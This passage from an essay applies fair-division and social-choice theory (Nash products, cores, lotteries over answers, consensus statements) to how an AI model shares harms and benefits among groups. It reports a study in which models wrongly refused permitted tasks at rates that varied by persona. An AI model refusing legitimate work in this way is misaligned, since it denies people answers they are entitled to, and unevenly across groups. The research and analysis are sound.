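Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe the equilibria as the *critical points* of the product of costs. These are the points on the efficient frontier (the set of Pareto optimal outcomes) where everyone has a positive cost and all the achievable outcomes lie on one side of the tangent to the curve of constant product. With goods, the tangent separates the achievable outcomes from those with a larger product, so only one point qualifies. With chores, both lie on the same side, and many points can qualify, including local minima of the product along the frontier.

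In one of the paper's examples, two people divide three chores. The first person's costs for a, b and c are 1, 3 and 1, and the second person's are 2, 1 and 1. There are four equilibria:

| The first person does | First person's cost | Second person's cost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a and half of c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| a and c | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a, c and a sixth of b | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.08 |

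The number of equilibria can grow exponentially. With six people and five chores, there can be 31. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest product, which here is the equal split.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) proved in the companion paper, *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, that with at least four people and two chores, no rule that always picks a single Pareto optimal, envy-free division can vary continuously with how burdensome people find the chores. A tiny error in estimating how burdensome one person finds a chore can therefore shift a large burden from one person to another. They consider a different rule more practical, under which everyone bears the same fraction of the burden they would bear if they did all the chores. In the example that fraction is a third, so the burdens are 1.67 and 1.33. This rule is continuous, but it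 can't always prevent envy.

Reducing the work can also make somebody worse off. Suppose two people each have an easy chore, with a burden of 1, and find the other's chore four times as hard. Each does their own. Then eight-ninths of the first person's chore disappears. Half of all the remaining work would be a burden of 0.72 for the second person, so a rule that guarantees nobody does worse than an equal split must move at least 28% of the second chore to the first person. That share alone gives the first person a burden of 1.11, more than before. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that no efficient rule with this guarantee can avoid such cases.

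Bundles that mix goods and chores are easier to handle than they look, because the people sharing one can pass items to each other so that they all gain, all lose or all break even. If c in the three-chore example were a good worth 3 to each person, both could gain, and the ordinary Nash product would give each a utility of 0.5. If c were worth 2, both would break even. If it were worth 1, both would lose, and the theory of chores would apply. People can't pass items to each other in this way when a single policy applies to everyone.

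### Harms that everyone shares

A model's errors can fall on some groups more than others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to judge how polite or offensive a text was while adopting different personas. The models should always have answered, but on average they refused about 15% of the time when told to adopt the persona of a Black person, 12% for a white person and 4% for an able-bodied person. Personas had less effect in more capable models, and the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona did. A developer who changes how readily a model refuses affects all groups at once.

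Cookson and colleagues study this kind of choice, which economists call a choice among public bads. A lottery $x$ selects one option for everyone, party $i$ has an expected cost $c_i(x)$, and every option has a positive cost for at least one party. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) had already defined a Lindahl equilibrium for shared harms. Cookson and colleagues found that this equilibrium could select an option with costs (0, 4) when (0, 3) was available. They added a condition that rules this out and proved that the equilibria meeting it are exactly the lotteries that satisfy the inequality above.

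However, a choice can satisfy the inequality and still be unfair. One way to satisfy it is to consider only the options that harm the fewest parties and choose the one with the smallest product of the harms to those parties. If one option harms only the first party and another harms only the second, always harming the first party satisfies the inequality.

Requiring every party to bear some harm removes these solutions. For chores, this leaves exactly the market equilibria, but for shared harms it may leave no solution. For example, if two options harm two parties by (1, 2) and (0, 3), the only proportionally fair policy always uses the second option. The requirement excludes that policy because the first party bears no harm.

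A larger group can also be worse off because of its size. Suppose option A harms each of 90 people by 1 unit and doesn't affect the other 10, while option B harms each of those 10 by 1 unit and doesn't affect the 90. If the policy chooses A with probability $p$, the inequality requires $0.9/p\ge1$ and $0.1/(1-p)\ge1$. If both groups must bear some harm, the only solution is $p=0.9$, so the policy harms the 90 people 90% of the time.

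In Cookson and colleagues' version, two people suffer from the first option and one from the second, and the first option gets a probability of 2/3. If one of the two had stayed away, it would have got 1/2, so that person is worse off for taking part. This happens because, among mixtures of two such options, the rule maximises the product of costs, in which a larger group counts for more. An additional person here suffers the same harm as the others, whereas with chores they would take over some of the work.

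### Two replacements for the core

The core for benefits lets a group $S$ of the $n$ people leave and choose the policy with probability $|S|/n$, but the group gets nothing otherwise. When outcomes are harmful, getting nothing is the best possible result. Any group that bears some cost and doesn't include everyone could suffer less by leaving and choosing the same policy with that probability, so no policy would be in the core. For chores, economists avoid this by making a departing group do all the chores itself and then counting only $|S|/n$ of the cost. But a group generally can't take on all of a shared harm, because the option it chooses also affects outsiders.

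Cookson and colleagues propose two replacements. In the *bounded-externality core*, a group's claim depends on how much its alternative harms everyone else. A group $S$ can object to a lottery $x$ if there are a lottery $y$ and a number $\alpha\ge0$ such that

$$c_i(y)\le\alpha\,c_i(x)\ \text{ for outsiders},\qquad c_i(y)\le\frac{n-(n-|S|)\,\alpha}{|S|}\,c_i(x)\ \text{ for members},$$

with at least one strict inequality. A lottery is in this core if no group can object. When $\alpha=0$, the alternative costs outsiders nothing, and the group can object even if it costs members up to $n/|S|$ times what they bear now, as with chores. When $\alpha=1$, the alternative must be better for someone and worse for no one.

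Every proportionally fair lottery that gives all parties a positive cost is in this core. If a group could object, the ratios $c_i(y)/c_i(x)$ would add up to less than $(n-|S|)\alpha+n-(n-|S|)\alpha=n$, which proportional fairness rules out.

The *completion core* instead gives a group control of $|S|/n$ of the probability and assumes the worst about the rest. A group can object if some lottery $y$ satisfies

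$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,c_i(y)+\frac{n-|S|}{n}\,c_i^{\max}\le c_i(x)$$

for every member, strictly for at least one, where $c_i^{\max}$ is the party's highest possible cost. Applied to a single party, this gives individual fair share, which means that each party's cost is at least $1/n$ of the way down from its worst to its best. This is a weak promise when there are many parties. With 100 of them, a party might get only 1% of the possible improvement.

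The two definitions can conflict even with two parties and two options. To make Cookson and colleagues' example concrete, suppose the options are a cautious and a permissive setting of a model:

| | Cautious | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to party 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cost to party 2 | 0 | 1 |

The bounded-externality core requires the permissive setting every time, because party 1 could bear all the harm itself by choosing the cautious setting, for a loss of 1. Its half share of that loss is 1/2, so it can object to any policy that gives it a larger loss, which includes every policy that ever uses the cautious setting. Party 2 therefore always gets its worst outcome, although its individual fair share is a loss of at most 1/2. The completion core allows only an even chance of each setting, with a loss of 0.75 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2.

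The conflict disappears if, for each party, some option harms only that party. Proportionally fair lotteries with positive costs then always exist and belong to both cores, and no party bears more than $1/n$ of its worst cost. Chores meet this condition because one person can do all of them, but a model's errors probably don't, since a setting that makes the model wrongly refuse one person's requests will usually make it refuse other people's too.

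### Turning harms into benefits

Cookson and colleagues' own rule, *Flipped-MNW* (for "maximum Nash welfare"), replaces each cost with the amount by which it falls short of the party's worst:

$$v_i(a)=c_i^{\max}-c_i(a).$$

The Nash rule then selects the lottery with the largest product of these benefits. In the example, party 1 gets a benefit of 1/2 from the permissive setting and party 2 gets 1 from the cautious one, so the rule uses each setting half the time. In the example with groups of 90 and 10 people, the rule harms the larger group only 10% of the time.

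The rule's result is always in the completion core. Substituting $c_i=c_i^{\max}-v_i$ into the condition for an objection gives $\frac{|S|}{n}v_i(y)\ge v_i(x)$, which is the condition for an objection under the ordinary core. A lottery with the largest Nash product is always in the ordinary core, so it is in the completion core too. The rule also ensures that nobody does better by not participating.

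These guarantees have a drawback when the harms really are chores. In one of Cookson and colleagues' examples, three people divide two chores, with disutilities of 1 and 5 for the first person, 1 and 6 for the second, and 6 and 6 for the third. Flipped-MNW gives them expected disutilities of 0.5, 1 and 5.4. If one person were picked at random to do both chores, the third person's expected disutility would be only 4.

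The rule also violates a counterpart of Nash's third condition, which requires the chosen harms to stay the same when other possibilities disappear. Suppose two options harm the parties by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Symmetry requires choosing between them by coin toss, so each party's expected harm is 1/2. Now suppose the second option instead harms each party by 1/2. Harms of (1/2, 1/2) are still achievable and nothing new has become possible, so the condition requires the model to use the new option every time. But this always gives party 2 its worst outcome, which individual fair share forbids. The same argument works for any number of parties, so no rule can satisfy symmetry, this condition and individual fair share together.

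Flipped-MNW tosses a coin between the two remaining options, with harms of 0.75 and 0.25. Whether that is fairer than (1/2, 1/2) depends on whether people are entitled to be free from harm or only to do better than their worst possible outcome.

Using the worst outcome as the zero also brings back the problem that options nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the model also has a reckless setting that harms party 1 by 10 and party 2 by 1. Party 1's benefits from the cautious and permissive settings become 9 and 9.5, so the difference between them has little effect on the product. The rule then always uses the cautious setting, and the harm to party 1 rises from 0.75 to 1.

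Cookson and colleagues leave open whether some rule can combine the strengths of Flipped-MNW with those of the solutions for chores.

### Harms and benefits on one scale

Before combining harms with benefits, a designer has to decide what counts as no harm. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 5% of a group's requests and each correct answer is worth 1. The group gains 95 per 100 requests compared with having no model, but loses 5 compared with having a model that makes no errors. Halving the errors raises the gain by less than 3% but halves the loss. A rule based on percentage changes will therefore treat the same improvement as minor or major depending on the comparison. The choice of comparison also determines whether the theory of shared harms applies, because if the comparison is with having no model, not deploying one is an option that harms nobody.

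The designer also needs to know how much benefit a unit of harm cancels for each party, because the Nash product requires a single number per party, even though it avoids comparing one party's units with another's. Suppose an open policy gives two parties a benefit of 10 each and does 4 units of harm to the second, while a guarded policy gives each a benefit of 6 and harms nobody. If a unit of harm cancels one unit of benefit, the open policy has the higher product, 60 to 36. If it cancels two, the guarded policy has the higher product, 36 to 20. If it cancels three, the open policy leaves the second party below zero. The designer could infer this rate from a party's own choices among lotteries, but not from a count of the model's errors.

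OpenAI made such a choice when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a response's helpfulness by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation of the safety policy scores 0 for safety, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. Lesser violations allow a trade-off, in which a perfectly helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 earns less than a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.6. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, this approach made answers safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But each response gets only one safety score, which doesn't show who would be harmed, so the formula can't ensure that harms are shared fairly among groups.

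A rule can also treat harms and benefits separately. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 voters choose 10 of 27 candidates. Sixty voters approve of 17 candidates. The other 40 approve of the remaining 10 and oppose 7 of the majority's 17. If each candidate's score is the votes for minus the votes against, the winners are the 10 majority candidates whom nobody opposes, and the minority gets nobody it approves of.

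If keeping out an opponent counts as much as electing a favourite, the minority has already used some of its influence and may deserve fewer than four seats, but if representation and protection are separate rights, it still deserves four. The same question arises when people vote on principles for an AI model. Kraiczy and colleagues mention an exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let about 1,000 Americans approve or disapprove of principles for a constitution.

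When everyone has to live with the whole set of principles, protecting each group may matter more than representing it. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, therefore give each group veto power in proportion to its size. For example, if two of five candidate guidelines will be chosen, a majority that ranks two of them above two others can insist that at least one of the lower pair is left out. They prove that a selection that respects every group's veto always exists. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply a similar idea to choosing one AI-generated statement from a practically unlimited supply, using only a sample of statements and voters.

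Vetoes based on rankings need neither a zero point nor an exchange rate between harm and benefit. But a ranking doesn't show whether a group's last choice would be a minor annoyance or a disaster.

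## One answer or a lottery over answers

The core guarantee that comes with proportional influence applies to lotteries over answers. Suppose 60% of people want answer A, 40% want answer C, and neither group values the other's answer. The Nash product, weighted by group size, leads to a model that gives A 60% of the time and C 40%. Each group then gets exactly what its share of influence could secure. A model that always gives the same answer can't do this, because always answering A leaves the minority with nothing, although its share is worth 0.4, and always answering C leaves the majority with nothing, although its share is worth 0.6.

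These two fixed answers tie, because both have a product of zero. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) breaks such ties by first giving as many people as possible a positive utility, then maximising the product among those people, which selects A. If each group valued the other's answer at 0.1, A would win by about 0.40 to 0.25. In both cases the best single answer is the majority's, as it would be under the sum rule.

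Requiring a single answer can give an even worse result when a poor compromise is available. Suppose a third answer, D, is worth 0.05 to everyone. D wins because it is the only single answer with a positive product, even though the lottery between A and C is worth 12 times as much to the majority and 8 times as much to the minority. When lotteries are allowed, the product gives D some probability only if D is worth more than 0.5 to everyone. Once D is worth 0.6, the product chooses it with certainty, so requiring a single answer no longer changes the result.

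Another version of the core still applies when only one answer can be chosen, but it guarantees very little. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* defines the core for committee elections so that a group can object only if its share of the population entitles it to at least one whole seat. Choosing one answer is like filling a single seat, which takes everyone's share combined. Even 99% of the population can't object, so an answer is outside the core only if everyone strictly prefers another.

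### The person who sees one draw

The guarantee for lotteries applies to expected utility before the draw. Someone who wants C and asks once has a 60% chance of getting nothing. Someone who asks 100 such questions will get the preferred answer about 40 times, and nearly always between 30 and 50 times. A frequent user or a large group therefore gets the preferred answer close to 40% of the time, unlike someone with a single question.

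The guarantee also applies equally to a draw for every conversation and a single draw before the model's release, because both give the groups expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But after a single draw, one group would get nothing for as long as the model was in use. Anyone who cares about results as well as chances should want frequent draws. A developer can also remove the lottery by accident if the model always returns its most probable response, which turns a 60/40 policy into one that always answers A.

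Randomising can also harm the person who asks. Two neighbours with the same question about a lease may get opposite advice, and neither can tell from the answer that the point is contested. A response that sets out both positions avoids this, and the product selects it if both groups value it at 0.6 or more. If the answer affects only the person asking, the model can let that person choose the perspective. Lotteries therefore have a fairly narrow role, for questions that come up often, affect other people and have no good compromise. They are hardest to defend when a single draw has large and permanent effects, as when a model acts on someone's behalf instead of answering a question.

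### A lottery over whole statements

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the lottery guarantee to generated text. Their system takes people's written opinions on an issue and produces a statement meant to reflect all of them. It builds the statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it considers only a few likely next tokens, so the possible statements form a tree. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions made in steps.)

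A language model prompted with a person's opinion stands in for that person. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability $\pi_i$ to each possible next token. Person $i$'s utility for a complete statement $X=(a_1,\dots,a_\ell)$ is the probability that this stand-in would write exactly that statement:

$$u_i(X)=\prod_{t=1}^{\ell}\pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

These utilities are never negative, and they have a built-in zero, a statement that the stand-in would never write. The algorithm then has three steps:

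1. List every statement in the tree and compute each person's utility for it.
2. Find the lottery $p$ over statements that maximises $\sum_i\log\sum_X p(X)\,u_i(X)$.
3. Turn the lottery into next-token probabilities. After a given beginning, each token's probability is the share of the remaining lottery that continues with that token.

For example, suppose the lottery gives "tax cars" 50%, "tax fuel" 30% and "ban cars" 20%. The first word is "tax" with probability 0.8, and after "tax" the next word is "cars" with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Multiplying the two gives 0.5, the lottery's probability for "tax cars". The fractions cancel in the same way for every answer, so writing token by token reproduces the lottery. The lottery is in the core because it has the largest Nash product.

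Blair and Larson checked this on a small artificial tree with three branches at each of four steps, giving 81 possible statements. One parameter controlled how polarised the simulated people were. For every possible coalition, they calculated the largest factor by which all its members could multiply their utilities using the coalition's proportional share of the probability. Under the Nash lottery the factor stayed at 1 however polarised people were, so no coalition could gain. When the model always produced the statement with the highest total utility, the possible gains became very large as polarisation increased. They also grew, but more steadily, when it chose among the 81 statements at random. A theorem already guaranteed the result for the Nash lottery, so the test is more informative about how badly the alternatives do.

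In practice, the statements are hard to list, since two options at each of 50 steps give about $10^{15}$ of them. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens at once, which shortens the tree but leaves out many statements. The resulting lottery is in the core of the remaining statements, but they prove that the loss from leaving out the others can be arbitrarily large. If the blocks exclude a statement that two people both value at 0.9 and leave only one that both value at 0.01, the best product falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. No coalition could object, because the better statement is no longer on the list.

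The utilities are a more serious weakness. Suppose each of two people has a stand-in that gives every token of that person's favourite statement a probability of 0.3, every token of a compromise 0.282 and every token of the other person's favourite 0.24. If statements are one token long, the compromise gives each person a utility of 0.282, while a coin flip between the favourites gives 0.27. If they are 50 tokens long, the compromise has only 4.5% of the utility of a person's favourite, and the coin flip has 11 times the utility of the compromise for both people. Longer texts therefore make the Nash product less likely to select a compromise, for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants.

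Blair and Larson tested whether these probabilities reflect people's views, using 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements on it. The probabilities matched the ratings better as the stand-in saw more of a person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe the match as still somewhat low when it saw the whole opinion. Their test averaged the log-probability over tokens, which removes most of the effect of length, but the utilities in the core guarantee aren't averaged this way.

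### When only one statement will do

To choose a single statement, Blair and Larson switch to the worst-off rule because they think a consensus statement should be acceptable to everybody. They also switch to measuring utility by the logarithm of each probability. This doesn't change which statement the worst-off rule picks, but it would matter for other rules. For example, the sum rule applied to the logarithms picks the same statement as the Nash rule applied to the probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If two people's stand-ins give one statement probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and another 0.15 each, the Nash rule picks the first, because its product is 0.04 and the second's is 0.0225. The worst-off rule picks the second, because its lowest probability is 0.15 and the first's is 0.1.

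The full tree is too large to search, so they use two shortcuts. Beam search keeps the four partial statements that are best for the least satisfied person and extends each one. Finite lookahead examines all continuations a few tokens ahead before choosing the next token. The comparison includes a version of the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that writes candidate statements and holds a vote on them. The scores below are averages over three issues and measure how unexpected the statement is to the least satisfied person's stand-in, so lower is better.

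| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted version | 9.67 |

Both search methods optimise almost exactly what this test measures. In further tests with another language model, taking the best of 50 ordinary samples beat beam search on all three measures. For one measure, GPT-4.1 ranked six statements on each person's behalf, and the average worst rank was 3.33 for the best of 50 and 5.07 for beam search. A good statement evidently doesn't need to be built token by token. Blair and Larson have no fairness guarantee for the single-statement case, and they recommend treating the results as contributions to a discussion rather than binding decisions.

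### Prompt by prompt, or over all prompts

A model that answers many prompts can share influence without randomness by letting different groups prevail on different prompts. In the earlier example, two equal groups disagree about how to answer both prompts, but group 1 has 0.9 of its utility at stake in the first and group 2 has 0.9 at stake in the second. Maximising the product on each prompt separately leads to two coin flips and gives each group an expected utility of 0.5. Maximising it over both prompts together lets each group win the prompt it cares about more and gives each 0.9.

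Applying the rule prompt by prompt fails because rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change which outcome maximizes the product. Issue 1 is worth 0.9 to one group and 0.1 to the other, but taken alone it gets the same coin flip as if the stakes were equal. How much more a group cares about one issue than the other affects the result only when the rule is applied to both issues together. Each coin flip is in the core for its own prompt, yet both groups would give up the two coin flips for a certain win on the issue that matters more to them.

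This exchange also protects small groups. Suppose group 1 is a share $w$ of the population, and start from the policy in which each group wins its own issue. Giving group 1 slightly more of issue 2 raises the weighted sum of logarithms at the rate $w\times0.1/0.9$ and lowers it at the rate $(1-w)\times0.9/0.9$. The gain is larger only if $w$ is above 0.9, so a minority of at least 10% wins its issue outright. A minority of 5% still gets its answer on that issue half the time. The sum rule would make the same exchange even if it were applied to each prompt separately, as long as the groups' utilities were in comparable units. If the groups were equal in size but group 1's utilities were ten times as large, the sum rule would give group 1 both issues.

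Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging each party's reward over all prompts before multiplying. This also partly offsets the loss from restricting the model to one fixed response per prompt. If groups of 60% and 40% disagree equally strongly on ten equally common prompts, a model can give the majority's answer to six and the minority's to four. The groups then get average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, as they would from a lottery.

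Such exchanges are fair to a group only if the members who lose on one issue also gain on the other. If the members of group 2 who lose on issue 1 don't care about issue 2, they get nothing in return, even though the group's average rises.

### When every issue needs one outcome

Conitzer and colleagues study this kind of exchange without lotteries. In their example, Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Indian, but they are also going to see a film, so one of them can choose the restaurant and the other the film. In general, $n$ people choose one outcome for each of several issues, and a person's utility is the sum of their utilities from each issue. A person's proportional share is $1/n$ of the utility they would get if every issue went their way.

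No rule can always deliver that share, since with two people and one issue somebody may get nothing. Conitzer and colleagues ask instead for *proportionality up to one issue*, meaning each person could reach their proportional share by changing the outcome of a single issue. They prove that the outcome with the largest Nash product always satisfies this and is Pareto optimal.

The proof of proportionality is short when everyone has positive utility. Suppose the product is at its largest, but person $i$ would fall short whichever single issue changed. Rescale utilities so that $i$'s proportional share is 1 and everyone else's current utility is 1. Person $i$'s utility $u$ is then below 1, and the product equals $u$. Changing an issue to $i$'s favourite outcome gives $i$ some gain $g$ and costs the others at most $\ell$, the total they now get from that issue. Over all issues, the gains add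 up to $n-u$, which is more than $n-1$, and the losses add up to $n-1$. So on some issue $g>\ell$. Person $i$ would still fall short after that change, so $u+g<1$. Losses that add up to at most $\ell$ leave the others' product at $1-\ell$ or more, so the new product is at least

$$(1-\ell)(u+g)>(1-\ell)(u+\ell)=u+\ell(1-u-\ell)\ge u.$$

The change would therefore raise the product, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its largest.

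This guarantee is nearly full proportionality when a few parties share thousands of prompts. It protects no one when there are no more issues than people, because each person's most important issue is then worth at least their whole proportional share. With 100 people and 50 contested questions, someone could lose on all 50 and the guarantee would still hold.

The product can leave a person with very little in such cases. In an example based on a construction by Conitzer and colleagues, 100 people must decide 100 issues. The first person has a total utility of 0.06 but would gain 1 from any issue decided in their favor. On 99 of the issues, that decision would take almost everything from one other person. On the remaining issue, it would reduce each of the other 99 people's utility by about 3%. Deciding that issue for the first person would multiply their utility by about 17.7, but the other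 people's losses would together divide the product by about 18.7, so the first person wins none of the issues. If people took turns settling one issue each, even the last person would get at least 1.

Taking turns can miss compromises that everyone would prefer. Suppose two people must decide two issues. On each issue, each person's favourite outcome is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns gives each person 1, while two compromises would give each 4/3. Conitzer and colleagues study a version of the worst-off rule that measures each person's utility relative to what taking turns guarantees when that person goes last, then maximises the lowest, then the second lowest, and so on. They show that the result is Pareto optimal and meets the taking-turns guarantee in full, whereas maximising the Nash product ensures only $1/n$ of it. But this rule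 satisfies only half of proportionality up to one issue. These results give some formal support to Blair and Larson's switch to the worst-off rule for single outcomes, although that wasn't their reason for switching.

Lotteries restore the full proportional share. Conitzer and colleagues show this by replacing each issue with many small copies, so that changing one copy hardly matters. A language model that gets the same question thousands of times is already in roughly this position, since each answer is like one small copy.

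Protecting groups is harder than protecting individuals. When a shared choice consists of indivisible parts, the core can be empty, as *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) notes. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, found that the single outcome with the largest product can be far from even an approximate core. They get closer by adding a constant to each party's utility before multiplying, and looking for an outcome that small changes can't improve. When one outcome is chosen for each issue, this brings every group within two units of what the core requires, where one unit is the most a party can get from any single issue. An added constant weakened the guarantees for lotteries, but it helps here because it keeps parties whose utility is close to zero from outweighing everything else.

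Computation is another obstacle. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* reports that even getting within a fixed factor of the largest product is intractable in general, and that an outcome with a nearly maximal product can lose the guarantees for individuals. For committees chosen by approval votes, nobody knows whether the core is ever empty with more than eight voters, and checking whether a committee is in the core is also intractable. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* proposes a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and its search procedure found committees that meet this condition in real voting data.

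### High utility without a say

Even with lotteries, maximising the product can satisfy a party without ever giving it its favourite answer. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, study systems that repeatedly choose one option for several parties and learn its value to each from the results. They define a party's *decision share* as the probability that the system picks one of that party's favourite options. In their example, party 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.99, and party 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. If the system picks B with probability $p$, the product is $(1-0.01p)\,p$, which is largest at $p=1$. The system therefore always picks B, which gives party 1 a value of 0.99 but a decision share of zero.

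The product never picks A as long as party 1 values B at least half as much as A, so party 1 can lose much more than it does at 0.99 and still have no decision share. If B is worth 0.5 to party 1, it gets exactly half of its best utility, which is the minimum the product guarantees.

Caiata and colleagues propose maximising the product of decision shares instead of utilities. When each party has a single favourite, this gives every party an equal chance of getting its favourite, as random dictatorship does. The rule needs only first choices, so it avoids having to set a zero point for each party's utility. Its outcome also lies in a version of the core in which coalitions care about decision shares.

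The new rule can leave parties much worse off. In the example with 0.99, it picks each option half the time, which raises party 1's utility by 0.005 and halves party 2's. If two parties have opposed favourites and a compromise would give each a utility of 0.9, the rule never picks it, and each party gets 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they regard representation as valuable in itself.

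They compared the rules on 7,776 simulated cases and on utilities they derived from 50 people's rankings of four options. Each person has an equal share of the probability, and the representation score below is the fraction of these shares that the policy can assign to people's favourites.

| Rule | Representation, simulated | Total utility, simulated | Representation, rankings | Total utility, rankings |
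|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Product of utilities | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

Total utility is measured as a fraction of the highest possible. Caiata and colleagues conclude that their rule strikes the best balance among representation, total utility and equality. However, the rule maximises representation, and both rules scored at least 0.95 on equality in both tests. So the main trade-off in the rankings was between 24 points of representation and 9 points of total utility, and the tests don't measure which matters more.

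Their case for representation draws on research showing that people value a fair process apart from its result. One woman left court angry even though the judge had dismissed her traffic case, because the judge had never heard her evidence. She wanted a hearing, which a random chance of getting one's favourite answer does not provide. Under any of these rules, a developer could consult people about a model's behaviour and respond to their reasons.

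## Whether larger stakes should count for more

The Nash product ignores how much one party has at stake compared with another. Suppose one outcome is worth 100 to party 1 and 1 to party 2, and a second is worth 40 to party 1 and 2.6 to party 2. The products are 100 and 104, so the rule picks the second outcome, and party 2's gain of 1.6 outweighs party 1's loss of 60. The sum rule picks the first, by 101 to 42.6. If the policy may randomise, the product rule gives the first outcome a 48% chance, while the sum rule still gives it 100%.

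This is acceptable if the two parties' scales are unrelated, because comparing 60 with 1.6 is then meaningless. If party 2 multiplied its numbers by 100, its gain would become 160 and the product would still pick the second outcome.

The choice is harder to accept if the units are the same. If they are months of healthy life, for example, party 1 gives up five years so that party 2 can have about seven more weeks. If the numbers measured how well off each party is, one could defend the choice as favouring whoever has less, since party 1 still ends up with 15 times as much as party 2. In bargaining, though, they measure gains over the zero point, and a large gain may be a sign of need. Party 1 might be a patient who would die soon without the model's help, and party 2 a healthy person who would hardly notice its absence.

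Ignoring scale also protects the other parties from one that inflates all its numbers. But the rule cannot give extra weight to a party that truly has a hundred times as much at stake, because that party reports the same numbers as one that exaggerates a hundredfold.

A developer with independent evidence about stakes, such as medical records, could use it to set the weights. In the example, a weight of just over 51% for party 1 is enough for the first outcome to beat the second. But setting weights this way requires comparing stakes between parties, which the product was supposed to make unnecessary, and it once again gives parties a reason to exaggerate.

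### Stakes by a party's own measure

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine this problem in the most detail, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. They treat the theories as bargainers, weighted by the person's credence (degree of confidence) in each, and compare the result with maximising expected choiceworthiness, which amounts to the sum rule with credences as weights.

They distinguish two senses in which stakes can be high. A choice may matter more to one theory than to another, which the product can't register. Or it may matter more to a theory than other choices do by that theory's own standards, which the product can register. A condition they derive for two options shows how. Let party 1 prefer $a$ and party 2 prefer $b$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and zero point $d$. The product selects $b$ with certainty when

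$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}>\frac{u_1(a)-u_1(b)}{u_1(b)-u_1(d)}\cdot\frac{u_2(b)-u_2(d)}{u_2(b)-u_2(a)}.$$

If $b$ is certain, shifting a little probability to $a$ makes party 1's term in the weighted sum of logarithms rise at the rate $w_1$ times the first fraction, and party 2's term fall at the rate $w_2$ divided by the second. The shift therefore doesn't increase the sum when the inequality holds. Each fraction uses only one party's numbers, so the units cancel. In the opening example the right-hand side is $\frac{60}{40}\cdot\frac{2.6}{1.6}\approx2.44$, so party 2 would need about 71% of the weight to get its preferred outcome every time.

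A change therefore counts according to its size relative to a party's distance from its zero. If each party's zero is the worse of its two options, how strongly it prefers the other option doesn't affect the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who slightly prefers the taste of meat and has 60% credence that eating it is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. They think it may well be appropriate to refrain. With this zero, maximizing the product instead leads to a lottery with a 60% chance of eating the meat, however terrible that is under the second theory.

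### How much to decide at once

The second theory could do better if the person bargained over meat together with other choices, because it could then give up something it cares about less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on framing the problem of small worlds, and regard it as one of the two main objections to the product.

In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She is torn equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the extinction work. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing the one and slightly favours supporting homeless people.

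| Plan | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two choices separately, maximizing the product means tossing a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she chooses among the four plans, it means picking the second, which is worth 9 under both. The earlier example with two prompts has the same structure. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer either way, as long as the two issues are separable under each theory.

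The wide framing clearly gives the better result here. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can consider every choice they will ever face, and that any narrower boundary seems arbitrary. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, likewise thinks a defender of the product would need a principled way to separate one choice from the next.

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a person's options are the plans that the person can decide on at the time of choosing. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should choose among the four plans, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life.

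This answer suits a language model fairly well. Training sets the probabilities for all prompts together, so a developer can decide on a whole policy at once, which no human can do for a whole life. But the result still depends on which prompts are decided together. If one company's model handled Jenny's first issue and another company's model handled the second, both sides would again be left with coin tosses, even if each company applied the product correctly to its own prompts. The same could happen if the issues were split between one year's model and the next.

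### The wrong kind of caution

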